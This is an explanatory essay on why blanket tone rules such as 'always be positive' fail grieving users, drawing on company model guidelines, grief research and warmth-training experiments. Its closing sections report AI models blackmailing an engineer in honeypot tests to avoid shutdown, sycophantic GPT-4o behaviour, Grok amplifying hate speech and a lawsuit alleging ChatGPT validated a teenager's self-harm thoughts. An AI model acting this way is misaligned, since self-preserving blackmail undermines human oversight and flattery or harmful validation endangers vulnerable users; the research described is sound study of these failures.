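# "Always Be Positive": How Blanket Tone Rules for AI Models Fail in Grief

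## What a tone rule is, and what grief and rupture mean

Companies that build chat assistants on large language models usually tell the model how to sound as well as what to do. A tone rule is an instruction about how to sound, such as "be friendly", "be brief" or "always be positive". Most of the time nobody notices it. But when a user has just lost someone, a cheerful reply to the news can hurt even if everything else in it is correct.

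In an invented example, an online shop gives its customer-service assistant the instruction "always be positive". A customer writes, "Please cancel my order for the blue cardigan. It was for my mum's birthday and she died on Sunday." The assistant replies, "Absolutely, happy to help! I've cancelled your order and your refund is on its way. Have a wonderful day!"

This is competent customer service, because the refund is coming and the customer had to write only once. But the same answer would have suited someone who had picked the wrong size, and the mother's death made no difference to it. Nobody at the shop wanted that. Whoever wrote the instruction was probably thinking of late parcels and lost passwords.

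### Three places a tone rule can live

The shop's instruction sits in the system prompt, the text that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, advises them to set a role there and notes that even a single sentence makes a difference to behaviour and tone. Customers don't normally see this text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warns that users may be unaware of any developer instructions and that their goals may differ from the developer's. So the customer with the cardigan cannot tell whether the cheerfulness comes from a shop manager's instruction or is simply how the software talks.

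Tone can also come from training. A persona is the character and tone that a company trains or instructs a model to present. Even if the shop had written nothing about tone, the model could still have given the same sunny answer if training had favoured such answers, and there would be no tone rule to delete. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists personality among the aspects of behaviour that often need their own training techniques and go wrong in their own ways. It also acknowledges that a model can apply what it learned in training to new situations in ways the company did not intend.

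Users can also choose a style for themselves. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to ChatGPT in December 2025. Each can be set to More, Default or Less, and the choice applies to the current chat and to new ones, according to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also offers whole personalities, including a "Quirky" one that jokes and a "Cynical" one that teases. Even a rule the user picked can become unsuitable, since someone who turned enthusiasm up in March while preparing for a job interview may still have it on in June when their father dies. They can ask for a different tone in the conversation, but then they have to instruct the software while newly bereaved.

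A selected style sits on top of a trained persona, and a developer's system prompt can add a third layer in products built on the same model. Removing the shop's slogan would fix the reply only if the layers beneath it didn't have the same effect.

### Default or blanket mandate

A default disposition is the manner a model adopts unless the conversation calls for another. A blanket mandate is a behavioural rule stated without exceptions. "Be upbeat" can work as either, but "always be positive" is worded as a mandate, since "always" allows no exception, even for a customer whose mother has died.

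OpenAI describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and sorts them by what it takes to override them. Tone and style belong to the lowest level, called guidelines, which context alone can override. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which lifts the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentioned it. Truthfulness and objectivity sit at a higher level, and only an explicit instruction can override them. Under this scheme, a death in the family should be enough to override a cheerful tone, provided that tone is OpenAI's own stylistic default.

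The shop's sentence is a developer instruction, which outranks both OpenAI's guidelines and the user's requests. It therefore takes precedence over the tone that OpenAI chose for the model, an odd result for something as minor as tone. But the *Model Spec* also directs models to respect both the intent behind an instruction and its wording, and to set aside an instruction that they suspect is mistaken. The shop surely did not intend the model to wish newly bereaved customers a wonderful day. Only testing can show how a particular model resolves this conflict.

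Anthropic grants in *Claude's new constitution* that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps fixed rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. A shop manager reading transcripts can check a mandate like "always be positive" much more easily than "be positive when it fits". But Anthropic also warns that people can apply rules poorly in unforeseen situations or follow them too rigidly. Tone seems a weak candidate for a fixed rule. A model that is slightly too sober with a cheerful customer does little harm, but one that is too cheerful with someone whose mother has just died can hurt them.

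### Incongruent positivity

Almajed and ALdayel (2025) named that mistake in *Incongruent Positivity*, which compares human and model replies to people in distress. Incongruent positivity is a positive reply that does not fit the user's distress because it dismisses the distress, minimises it or is unrealistic. A reply can do more than one of these.

A dismissive reply invalidates the concern or passes over it. In Almajed and ALdayel's example, a student overwhelmed by homework is told to stop overthinking and move on. A minimising reply shrinks the problem with generic advice, as when a burned-out student is told that everyone goes through this and that water and daily walks will help. An unrealistic reply promises an outcome nobody can guarantee, as when a student who has failed the same test three times is told that they need only believe and everything will work out. The shop assistant's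 answer comes closest to the dismissive kind because it passes over the death completely, although it does not tell the customer that they are overreacting.

Incongruent positivity is easy to confuse with toxic positivity, which is an older and broader term. Toxic positivity is a general norm or way of coping in which a person or a whole social circle insists on good cheer in every situation and pushes negative feelings out of view, so calling someone's outlook toxic is a claim about a pattern over time. Incongruent positivity is a property of one reply to one message, and a reader can judge it by comparing the two texts, without diagnosing anybody. That makes it the more useful idea for chat assistants. A blanket mandate resembles toxic positivity in that it is a norm for every situation, but the employee who wrote it need not be in denial about anything.

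An empathic failure is any reply that misreads or disregards what the other person feels. Incongruent positivity is one kind. Other kinds involve no positivity, such as a cold reply to the cardigan message or one that assumes the customer is angry about the price.

### Grief, prolonged grief disorder and acute crisis

Grief is the ordinary response to losing someone close. For most people it eases with time, and the American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* states that its symptoms usually don't require mental health treatment, though they may sharpen again at various points. *Prolonged Grief Disorder* in the Johns Hopkins Guides, a clinical handbook, describes a common course in which acute grief peaks in the six months after the death and then gives way to acceptance. Not everyone follows this course. *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder*, a review of research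 on the diagnosis, states that how the person died, how close the bond was and who is around to help affect the process. Reminders can also set off fresh waves of grief.

A Danish cohort study gives some idea of how much the course of grief varies. In *Grief trajectories and long-term health effects in bereaved relatives*, Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) followed 1,735 people, each the closest relative of a terminally ill patient. They measured grief symptoms before the death, then six months and three years after it. Of these relatives, 670 had low levels at all three points and 107 had high levels at all three. Another 836 began with moderate or high levels while the patient was still alive and then improved. The remaining 122 started low and peaked at the six-month measurement. An assistant that expected the worst to be over after a few weeks could easily have misjudged that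 last group. The study took only three measurements and did not cover sudden deaths, but its results are hard to reconcile with any fixed timetable for grief.

Prolonged grief disorder is a diagnosis for the minority whose grief stays intense and disabling. The core of it is persistent longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them. The two main diagnostic manuals draw the line in different places:

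- Under the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the death must lie at least a year back for an adult, or six months for a child or adolescent. The person must also have had at least three of eight further symptoms, such as emotional numbness, disbelief or intense loneliness, nearly every day for the past month.
- Under the World Health Organization's ICD-11, in the wording that CISMeF's *Prolonged grief disorder* carries, the minimum is more than six months, and the grief must significantly impair the person's life.

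An adult nine months into severe grief could thus qualify under the ICD-11 but not yet under the DSM-5-TR. Both manuals also require that the grief exceed the norms of the person's society, culture or religion. Under the ICD-11, grief that lasts longer but stays within those norms is considered normal and is not diagnosed. The time and culture requirements were partly defensive. *Are time and culture useful and necessary diagnostic requirements* describes them as an attempt to placate critics who feared that a grief disorder would turn normal mourning into an illness.

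Estimates of how many bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder are disputed. The American Psychiatric Association gives 4 to 15 percent of bereaved adults. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, puts the figure at 3 to 4 percent in representative samples and argues that many higher estimates come from volunteers. People badly affected by a death are more likely to volunteer for grief research, and one review that Eisma cites found rates about three times higher in volunteer samples (16 percent against 5). The lower range looks more credible for the general population, which a shop's customers roughly resemble.

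Acute crisis is a separate matter, and means that someone may be in immediate danger, for instance because they are thinking of ending their life. The background section of *Ayahuasca-assisted meaning reconstruction therapy for grief*, a clinical trial protocol, notes that losing a parent, child or other first-degree relative significantly raises the mourner's risk of suicide. *Prolonged grief disorder* (2025), a review in *The Lancet*, also links the disorder to higher rates of suicidality. A person can therefore be in danger in the first week, long before the disorder can be diagnosed, or years later. Most grieving people are not in crisis, and a person in crisis need not have the disorder.

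The customer with the cardigan is only days into a loss, which is too soon for a diagnosis under either manual, and nothing in the message points to danger. This is almost certainly ordinary grief. The assistant only needs to acknowledge what the customer wrote, which takes no clinical skill.

### Alliance, rupture and repair

Psychotherapy researchers have a detailed vocabulary for what happens when a helper gets the tone wrong. It starts from the working alliance, which the psychologist Edward Bordin defined in 1979. Therapists of very different schools now share his definition, which Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, summarise as agreement on goals and tasks together with a bond of mutual trust and respect. For example, a client's goal might be to sleep through the night, and one task might be to keep a sleep diary. The bond lets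 the client admit to the therapist that they skipped the diary.

A rupture is a strain or breakdown in the alliance between client and therapist. They stop working together on the goals or tasks, or their bond suffers. Something roughly similar happened in the shop exchange. The customer and assistant agreed on the goal and completed the task, so the damage was only to the slight bond between them.

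Ruptures take two main forms. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) note in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* that either the client or the therapist can produce them, and that one rupture can combine both forms.

In withdrawal, a person moves away from the other person or from the work. They give minimal answers, change the subject or hide their feelings behind politeness. In the shop's chat, withdrawal might be no more than "ok thanks".

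In confrontation, a person moves against the other, with complaints, criticism or resistance. The customer might write, "Did you even read what I said?"

Withdrawal is harder to notice than confrontation and easy to mistake for satisfaction, particularly when the person stays pleasant. In *You can't really have a relationship with them*, Cirasola, Szegedi and colleagues (2024) studied recordings of a depressed 17-year-old who left therapy after seven of 28 planned sessions. The strongest sign of withdrawal was masking, in which she deferred to the therapist or showed feelings that did not match her story. It averaged 4.29 on a five-point scale, higher than avoiding the subject or shutting down. This is one patient, but her case shows how a relationship can fail while the client remains agreeable.

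Repair, or resolution, is what the therapist and client do to restore their collaboration and their bond. Cirasola and colleagues count a rupture as resolved when the two have a positive emotional connection and are working together again. They rated the sessions with the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), a manual for coding ruptures and repair strategies in recorded therapy.

Findings from therapy apply to chatbot conversations only by analogy. The customer came to cancel an order, did not agree to treatment and may never use the chat again. Zilcha-Mano and Muran's account of rupture also involves two people negotiating their needs for independence and closeness, which a shop's assistant does not do with a customer. The analogy holds best for signs that anyone can read in a transcript, such as a curt answer or a complaint. Masking carries over less well, because a rater in a therapy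 study can hear when a voice does not match the words, which is impossible with a typed "ok thanks". Results about whether patients recovered carry over least, since cancelling an order has no clinical outcome to measure.

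## What companies write about tone, and what happened in use

The shop's tone rule was three words long, but the companies that build the models write much more. In its *Model Spec*, under the heading "Be rationally optimistic", OpenAI asks the assistant to be generally hopeful and positive, but says this does not require a cheerful spin and that the assistant should not sugar-coat things or soften them too much.

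In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has been drawing for a while and is still bad at faces. OpenAI approves of a reply that agrees faces are hard and suggests practising one feature at a time, but rejects one that says the user is probably better than they think. Although the example does not involve grief, the rejected reply is a mild case of incongruent positivity, because the model has not seen the drawings and has no grounds for its reassurance.

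In its entry on warmth, OpenAI asks for frank friendliness and warns against replies that turn saccharine or lapse into "therapy speak". In one example, a user dreads Monday, and OpenAI rejects a reply full of hype songs and epic breakfasts as hyperbolic. OpenAI also aims to leave users energised, inspired and perhaps smiling. That aim suits grief badly, although OpenAI allows that simply feeling heard can have this effect.

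Warmth is a guideline, which context can override, but optimism ranks higher, as a user-level default that only an explicit instruction can override. A customer's mention of a death is therefore enough to switch off the playful side of the assistant's warmth, but not its optimism. This should matter little in practice, because OpenAI's optimism rule already limits cheerfulness.

A developer can override both. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises that customisation will never override any rule ranked above a guideline, so even the "Quirky" personality should not sugar-coat bad news. It encourages outside developers, such as the shop, to keep to the same limit but does not require them to.

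### OpenAI's example of a grieving user

OpenAI also gives an example about grief. A user writes that their father died last year, that they are still having a hard time, and that their friends seem tired of hearing about it. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant offers condolences, says that grief often lasts longer than people expect, and acknowledges how isolating it is when others want the user to move on. It suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal or a small project in the father's memory, and ends with an offer to listen. In the reply OpenAI rejects, the assistant tells the user that their friends aren't therapists and that they can either keep dwelling on the death or move forward.

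The rejected reply is harsh, not cheerful, so a developer could learn nothing about misplaced positivity from this example. OpenAI illustrates that mistake in another example, where a user says they might kill themselves and the rejected answer says that life holds many great things and that "it's important to be positive". That wording is nearly the shop's rule, but the example concerns an acute crisis. The customer with the cardigan is in no apparent danger and has not asked to talk about grief, so neither example quite fits this case.

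A more modest OpenAI rule fits the shop's reply better. It tells models not to wrap up a conversation with a line such as "Enjoy!" before the user has signalled that it is over. The shop's reply did this with "Have a wonderful day!"

OpenAI published this wording in October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record two later updates. The December 2025 update added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 update dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. Neither announcement mentions a change to the rules on optimism or warmth.

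### Anthropic's case for judgement

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and character the company wants its models to have, contrasts giving a model clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating judgement and values that it can apply in context. Anthropic generally prefers the second approach. Its previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, which it gave up because it came to believe that models need to understand why their makers want a behaviour in order to cope with situations nobody described to them.

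Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because it fixes the required conduct in advance, while "drive with due care" is a standard because somebody has to judge each case. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says Anthropic's constitution consists mostly of standards and argues that choosing them over rules has implications well beyond drafting style.

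Anthropic's constitution gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a bad rule for training a model. The technology news site The Decoder singled out the example in its report on the constitution. The advice would be right in some conversations, but most bereaved people need no treatment, and someone who wanted to talk about their father might take the referral as a polite way of ending the conversation.

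Anthropic's larger worry is that a model trained to give the referral even when it does not help the person could come to see itself as something that puts its own protection ahead of people's needs. It could then carry that attitude into conversations that have nothing to do with emotions. This is a prediction about training that only experiments can test. It would apply to a company that trained relentless cheerfulness into a persona, but not to the shop's sentence, because an instruction in a system prompt does not change the model's training.

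### How a blanket rule goes wrong

The trouble with "always be positive" starts with the shop manager not explaining the reason for the rule, which left the model with only a behaviour to reproduce. Perhaps the manager wanted customers to feel looked after, or was tired of curt replies about refunds. Either reason would have pointed the model towards a gentler answer to the customer whose mother had died.

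The manager was also picturing ordinary cases. When a parcel is late, a positive reply is usually also a kind one, so the manager had no reason to notice that the two can differ. A trial run on twenty typical messages would probably not have revealed the problem either, since few people mention a death when they write about an order.

The instruction does not single out such a message when one arrives. The news of the death takes up four words at the end of a request to cancel an order for a cardigan. The model has to infer that those words should affect the tone of its reply, and that they matter enough to override an instruction that says "always".

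The customer needs a gentler tone but hasn't asked for one. Even if they had written "please stop being so cheerful", OpenAI's order of authority would have ranked that request below the shop's instruction.

A capable model may well avoid the mistake by interpreting the instruction according to its purpose, as OpenAI tells its models to do. So this argument shows how the bad reply can happen, but not how often it does. The rule is still a poor one, because the model has to depart from it to treat bereaved customers decently.

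### The case for fixed rules

Companies still have good reasons to write firm rules. OpenAI argues that a written rule lets people tell whether a surprising behaviour is intended or a mistake. It also points out that a model has access only to the current conversation, which rarely includes the user's full situation. A specific rule replaces many separate judgement calls, so similar messages get similar answers.

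OpenAI does not expect greater intelligence to remove the need for written rules. It argues that a smarter model can solve harder mathematics without more rules, but that weighing one value against another is a different kind of problem, and that people cannot debate a policy that exists only as a model's judgement. OpenAI says "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure, and the same is true of a tone rule such as "be kind".

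Anthropic also concedes that clear rules make violations easier to identify, do not require trusting the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate.

A retailer could add its own reasons for a fixed tone rule. It may want customers to meet the same voice at every hour and in every branch and country. The manager may have information the model lacks, for instance that customers complained last year about a chatbot that offered sympathy when they only wanted a refund. A model left to choose its own tone can also misjudge, and might turn solemn with someone who is happily buying the tea their grandmother used to drink. A manager who has read a few transcripts like that could reasonably prefer a fixed rule whose faults are at least familiar.

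Testing is perhaps the most practical advantage. OpenAI has built a set of test scenarios from the *Model Spec*, which cover personality and tone as well as safety. It found overall compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 82 percent for GPT-5 Instant and 84 percent for GPT-5.3 Instant. Its "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, scored somewhat higher, at 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A small part of the improvement is due to OpenAI testing older models against newer policies. Outsiders can run such checks too. *SpecEval* (2025) audits how well models follow their makers' published guidelines, which in OpenAI's case include subjective traits such as empathy and rational optimism.

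But most of these benefits do not depend on the word "always". OpenAI's tests cover rules that vary with context, and the example of the grieving user, with its good and bad replies, could be used as a test case unchanged. Manipulation is a serious worry when a customer can talk an assistant into a refund, but a customer gains little by tricking it into offering condolences. The shop can keep its refund policy fixed while the assistant's tone varies. A brand can also stay consistent while its mood changes, just as a good shop assistant still sounds like the same person when they lower their voice.

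The blanket rule's predictability is harder to replace. A manager who relies on the model's judgement cannot know in advance what it will write to a bereaved customer. Under the rule, the manager has a fair idea of the reply, but it is the wrong one for that customer.

### Adding an exception

The shop could compromise by keeping the rule and adding an exception, such as "be positive unless the customer is upset". Conditional tone rules are common enough that OpenAI includes one in an invented system prompt for a customer-service assistant, which must use empathetic language when it refuses a refund to a customer who complains.

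That would not reliably catch the cardigan message, because its writer is polite and does not say how they feel. "Unless the customer mentions a death" would catch that message, but it could miss the customer who writes "we won't be needing the cot any more", and a model that applies it literally might include someone whose phone has died. It would also cover the cheerful buyer of the grandmother's tea. The manager could keep adding clauses, but each would cover only a case that somebody has thought of, which was the trouble with the original rule. How well a model can detect grief in a message is a separate, empirical question, and better detection would improve any version of the exception.

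An exception for grief also doesn't specify what should replace the cheerfulness. The rule "be positive unless the customer is grieving" would allow the harsh answer that OpenAI rejects in its grief example, which presents a choice between dwelling on a death and moving forward.

A better fix is to write the purpose into the rule. The shop might write, "Be positive so that customers feel looked after. When someone has bad news, acknowledge it briefly, be plain and kind, and then deal with the order." OpenAI's entry on optimism likewise explains what the optimism is for and rules out cheerful spin in the same passage. A sentence about bereavement is still worth adding as an example, since it takes little effort and would probably catch the most obvious cases. But stating the purpose means the model has to use judgement again, so the manager loses some of the predictability that made the fixed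 rule attractive.

### What happened when the tone changed

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model for most users. Peters reported in The Verge article *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’* that the company itself described the update's personality as overly flattering or agreeable. Flattery is a different fault from cheerfulness, which might lead an assistant to tell a mourner to look on the bright side. A flattering assistant might agree with a mourner who says the death was their fault.

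Four months later, users had the opposite complaint. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a tone that *Friend or Tool?* (2025), an NYU Stern commentary on the dilemma chatbot makers face, describes as noticeably "muted" and even "emotionless". After a backlash, OpenAI partly restored the older model, GPT-4o, within 24 hours. Simon Willison, a programmer who read users' reactions on Reddit at the time, reports in *31 posts tagged “ai-personality”* that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint. OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

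This doesn't show that users want as much warmth as they can get. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o had a strong reason to post, while people who preferred the plainer model had little reason to. Users were also losing a familiar product overnight, which annoys people whatever its tone. NYU Stern notes that friendliness drives engagement and revenue, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to give way.

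The same commentary reports that in August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued in California. They allege that ChatGPT validated his thoughts of self-harm, and that its design led it to encourage and validate whatever he expressed. The allegations concern a crisis rather than bereavement, but if they are true, the model was in effect following a blanket rule to affirm, with far worse consequences than a badly judged "wonderful day".

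OpenAI had already begun to route ChatGPT conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. On 3 October 2025, with guidance from mental health experts, it updated the faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to recognise distress more accurately, calm the conversation down and point people to crisis services where appropriate. Later that month it extended the *Model Spec*'s guidance to signs of delusion and mania. These changes should help a user in danger, but they would do less for someone who mentions a death while cancelling an order, because that message contains no sign of acute distress.

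OpenAI went on adjusting ordinary tone as well. Its release notes list these changes over five months:

| Date (2026) | Model | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more conversational default personality that adapts its tone better to context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured and grounded tone |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
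| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser-style phrases, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural everyday conversation, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |

OpenAI made the January change through a system prompt, the same method the shop used. The February and May updates also reached the API, which outside developers use to access OpenAI's models. A shop's assistant could therefore change its manner from one week to the next even if nobody at the shop had edited the instruction. A manager who tested "always be positive" in January would have had reason to test it again in March.

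In its April 2025 post on the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI had admitted to something close to over-soothing, saying that the model's replies had become too supportive and were insincere. Its release notes are vaguer. There, OpenAI attributes the changes of 3 March to user feedback about tone and says that such problems do not always show up in benchmarks, but it does not say that users felt patronised or over-comforted. A "more measured" tone in February might be a response to that complaint or to the opposite one, that the January version had become too chatty.

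Most of these episodes also provide little evidence about tone rules, because a company that replaces a model changes its personality, abilities and answer length all at once, and users complain about the whole. The clearest exception comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on X in July 2025. xAI removed and varied parts of Grok's instructions to find which were responsible. In the explanation that Willison reproduces, it traced the behaviour to a few lines, all about manner. They instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct, to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, and to answer like a human and keep things engaging. xAI found that together these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

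A short instruction about tone can change what a model will say, as it did with Grok. Replacing "always be positive" with "match the customer's mood" also looks risky, because an instruction to mirror people was among the causes of Grok's failure. With a grieving user, a model told to match moods could answer despair with despair. However, Grok's failure had nothing to do with grief, and xAI was investigating its own product after a public embarrassment.

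Systematic counts give a less selective picture than scandals do. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to the passage that Willison quotes, it found sycophancy in only 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. A model can thus perform acceptably on average but poorly on particular subjects. Bereaved people may well raise both relationships and spirituality, although the quoted figures do not include a separate rate for grief.

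### How many bereaved people use AI

Empathy's *Grief in the Age of AI* surveyed more than 6,000 bereaved adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. Nearly one in four of those who use AI had turned to it during bereavement, for comfort, for practical guidance or because nobody else was available. Of these, 97 percent reported a positive impact.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had not had all the support they needed after the death. Of those who felt unsupported, 22 percent told Empathy that they had most missed emotional closeness from family or friends, and 21 percent that they had most needed more time or flexibility to grieve. A cheerful brush-off from a chatbot might hurt such a person more than it would hurt someone with plenty of people to turn to.

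The survey needs careful reading. Empathy sells support to bereaved people, and in the press release on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country, a co-founder goes straight from the findings to the company's products. Local news sites that repeat the release add no independent evidence. The "one in four" is a share of AI users, and the share of all bereaved people would be lower. "Positive impact" also covers help with paperwork as well as comfort, so someone who found the chatbot useful for closing a bank account could report a good experience overall and still remember a hurtful reply.

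About one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put the share at 27 percent in May, but that figure also included social and personal uses. Half of that group used AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, and 39 percent had told it things they would not tell other people. Neither figure is specific to grief, and both leave out people like the customer with the cardigan, who never sought emotional support from a machine and mentioned a death only to explain the cancellation.

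The public is much less enthusiastic than Empathy's respondents. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and found that more of them thought chatbots hurt than help people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress, though many were unsure. Many respondents were presumably judging a practice they had never tried. Empathy's 97 percent has the opposite weakness, since it comes from people who chose to use AI, and people already put off by a chatbot's tone would have been less likely to do so.

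## Experiments that train a model to be warmer or to follow a rule

Launches such as GPT-5's change too many things at once to show the effect of tone alone. In a controlled experiment, researchers change a model's tone, keep everything else as constant as they can, and measure how the model's behavior changes.

### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to be warmer: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on example replies until its own replies resemble them.

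The examples came from real ChatGPT conversations donated by users. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 of the replies to sound warmer. Its instructions, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to show empathy specific to the user's situation, offer sincere reassurance, sound like a trusted friend and leave every factual detail unchanged. The conversations were an even mix of factual, technical, creative and other requests, so the models saw warm replies to almost every kind.

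Ibrahim and colleagues then tested each model before and after the training on four sets of questions with checkable answers. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the set. After warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise in the main analysis was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably reflects particular models and conditions, so 7.43 is the better figure for a plain question.

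The damage was worse when users were sad. Adding a short expression of sadness to the question widened the gap between the warm and original models to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, and it shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistakes. When users stated a wrong answer as their own belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the message also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user who has been feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

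A grieving son might write that he thinks his rows with his mother gave her cancer. His message combines sadness with a false belief, and a model that agreed with him would confirm guilt he has no reason to feel. This example goes beyond the data, because Ibrahim and colleagues added ready-made statements of feeling to quiz questions and did not score replies to bereaved people. They did find early signs that warm models also affirm users too much when giving personal advice.

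### Was it the warmth?

Any retraining can damage a model, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates that ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They also made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the test conditions.

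Warmth is therefore the most likely cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but length explains little of the effect, since adjusting for it only reduced the average gap to 6.99 points. A developer who ran only standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would have seen almost nothing wrong, because the warm models kept their scores, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

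The evidence on safety is mixed. In this study, the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Training a model to be colder preserved its accuracy on quiz questions, but it would not help the shop. A concise, neutral confirmation of the cancelled order would still leave the mother's death unacknowledged, as the cheerful one did.

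The shop used a system prompt and did no training. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested this approach, putting their warmth instructions into the system prompts of three models. Accuracy again fell, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated wrong beliefs. Overall, the effect was smaller than with training and less consistent across models and tasks. As with Grok, an instruction about tone affected more than tone. A bereaved customer might write that they think the shop waives its return fee after a death, and an assistant told to be warm might agree even though the shop has no such policy.

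The warmth instructions, however, asked for empathy and validation of the user's feelings, which the shop's positivity rule does not mention, so a warm model might well have answered the cardigan message better than the shop's assistant did. The experiment is still relevant to the shop because a change meant to affect only the models' manner also changed the content of their answers. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected.

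### Training with reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, training that changes too little. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in honeypots, which are invented dilemmas that give a model a goal and an unethical way of reaching it. For instance, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown.

Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a dilemma very similar to those in the tests and behaved correctly. After they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts, its rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

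They then generated replies to the same kind of dilemma with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as a reminder to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. In these replies, the assistant still resisted the temptation but more often explained why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) lowered it to about 1 percent.

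The most efficient dataset hardly resembled the tests. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives a considered answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the improvement from the larger set, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19 percent.

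Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and some showed a character staying calm or setting boundaries. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Training a model on cases that resemble the test can also make it look better than it is. Anthropic used honeypot cases in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the training cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

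A company that wanted gentler replies to grief could make the same mistake. It could train a model on thousands of kind answers to messages like "my mum died on Sunday" and get a near-perfect score when testing it on similar messages, but the model might still reply cheerfully to the customer who no longer needs the cot. Training on answers that explain why cheerfulness would hurt might help in a wider range of situations, and so might training on conversations in which a user asks how to write to a bereaved friend. Kutasov and colleagues did not test anything like this.

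They do accept that training directly on a problem makes sense when the problem is narrow, such as a single known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. But "always be positive" covers every kind of bad news, so an assistant that is too cheerful with mourners would probably also be too cheerful with a customer who had lost a job or received a frightening diagnosis. Training it only on bereavement might not help those customers.

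Blackmail and sabotage are very different from tone, so the analogy is loose. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, most of them small or mid-sized. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

### Too far and not far enough

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a less encouraging account of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These remarks are background to a research plan and carry less weight than a measured result, but they agree with what happened when Anthropic trained on honeypots.

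The honeypot result seems to contradict the warmth experiment, in which a change of style also affected what the models said about medical facts, but the two kinds of training differed in scope. The warmth training covered every kind of request, so nothing in it limited the new style to one kind. The honeypot training covered only one kind of situation, and much of the improvement was limited to that situation.

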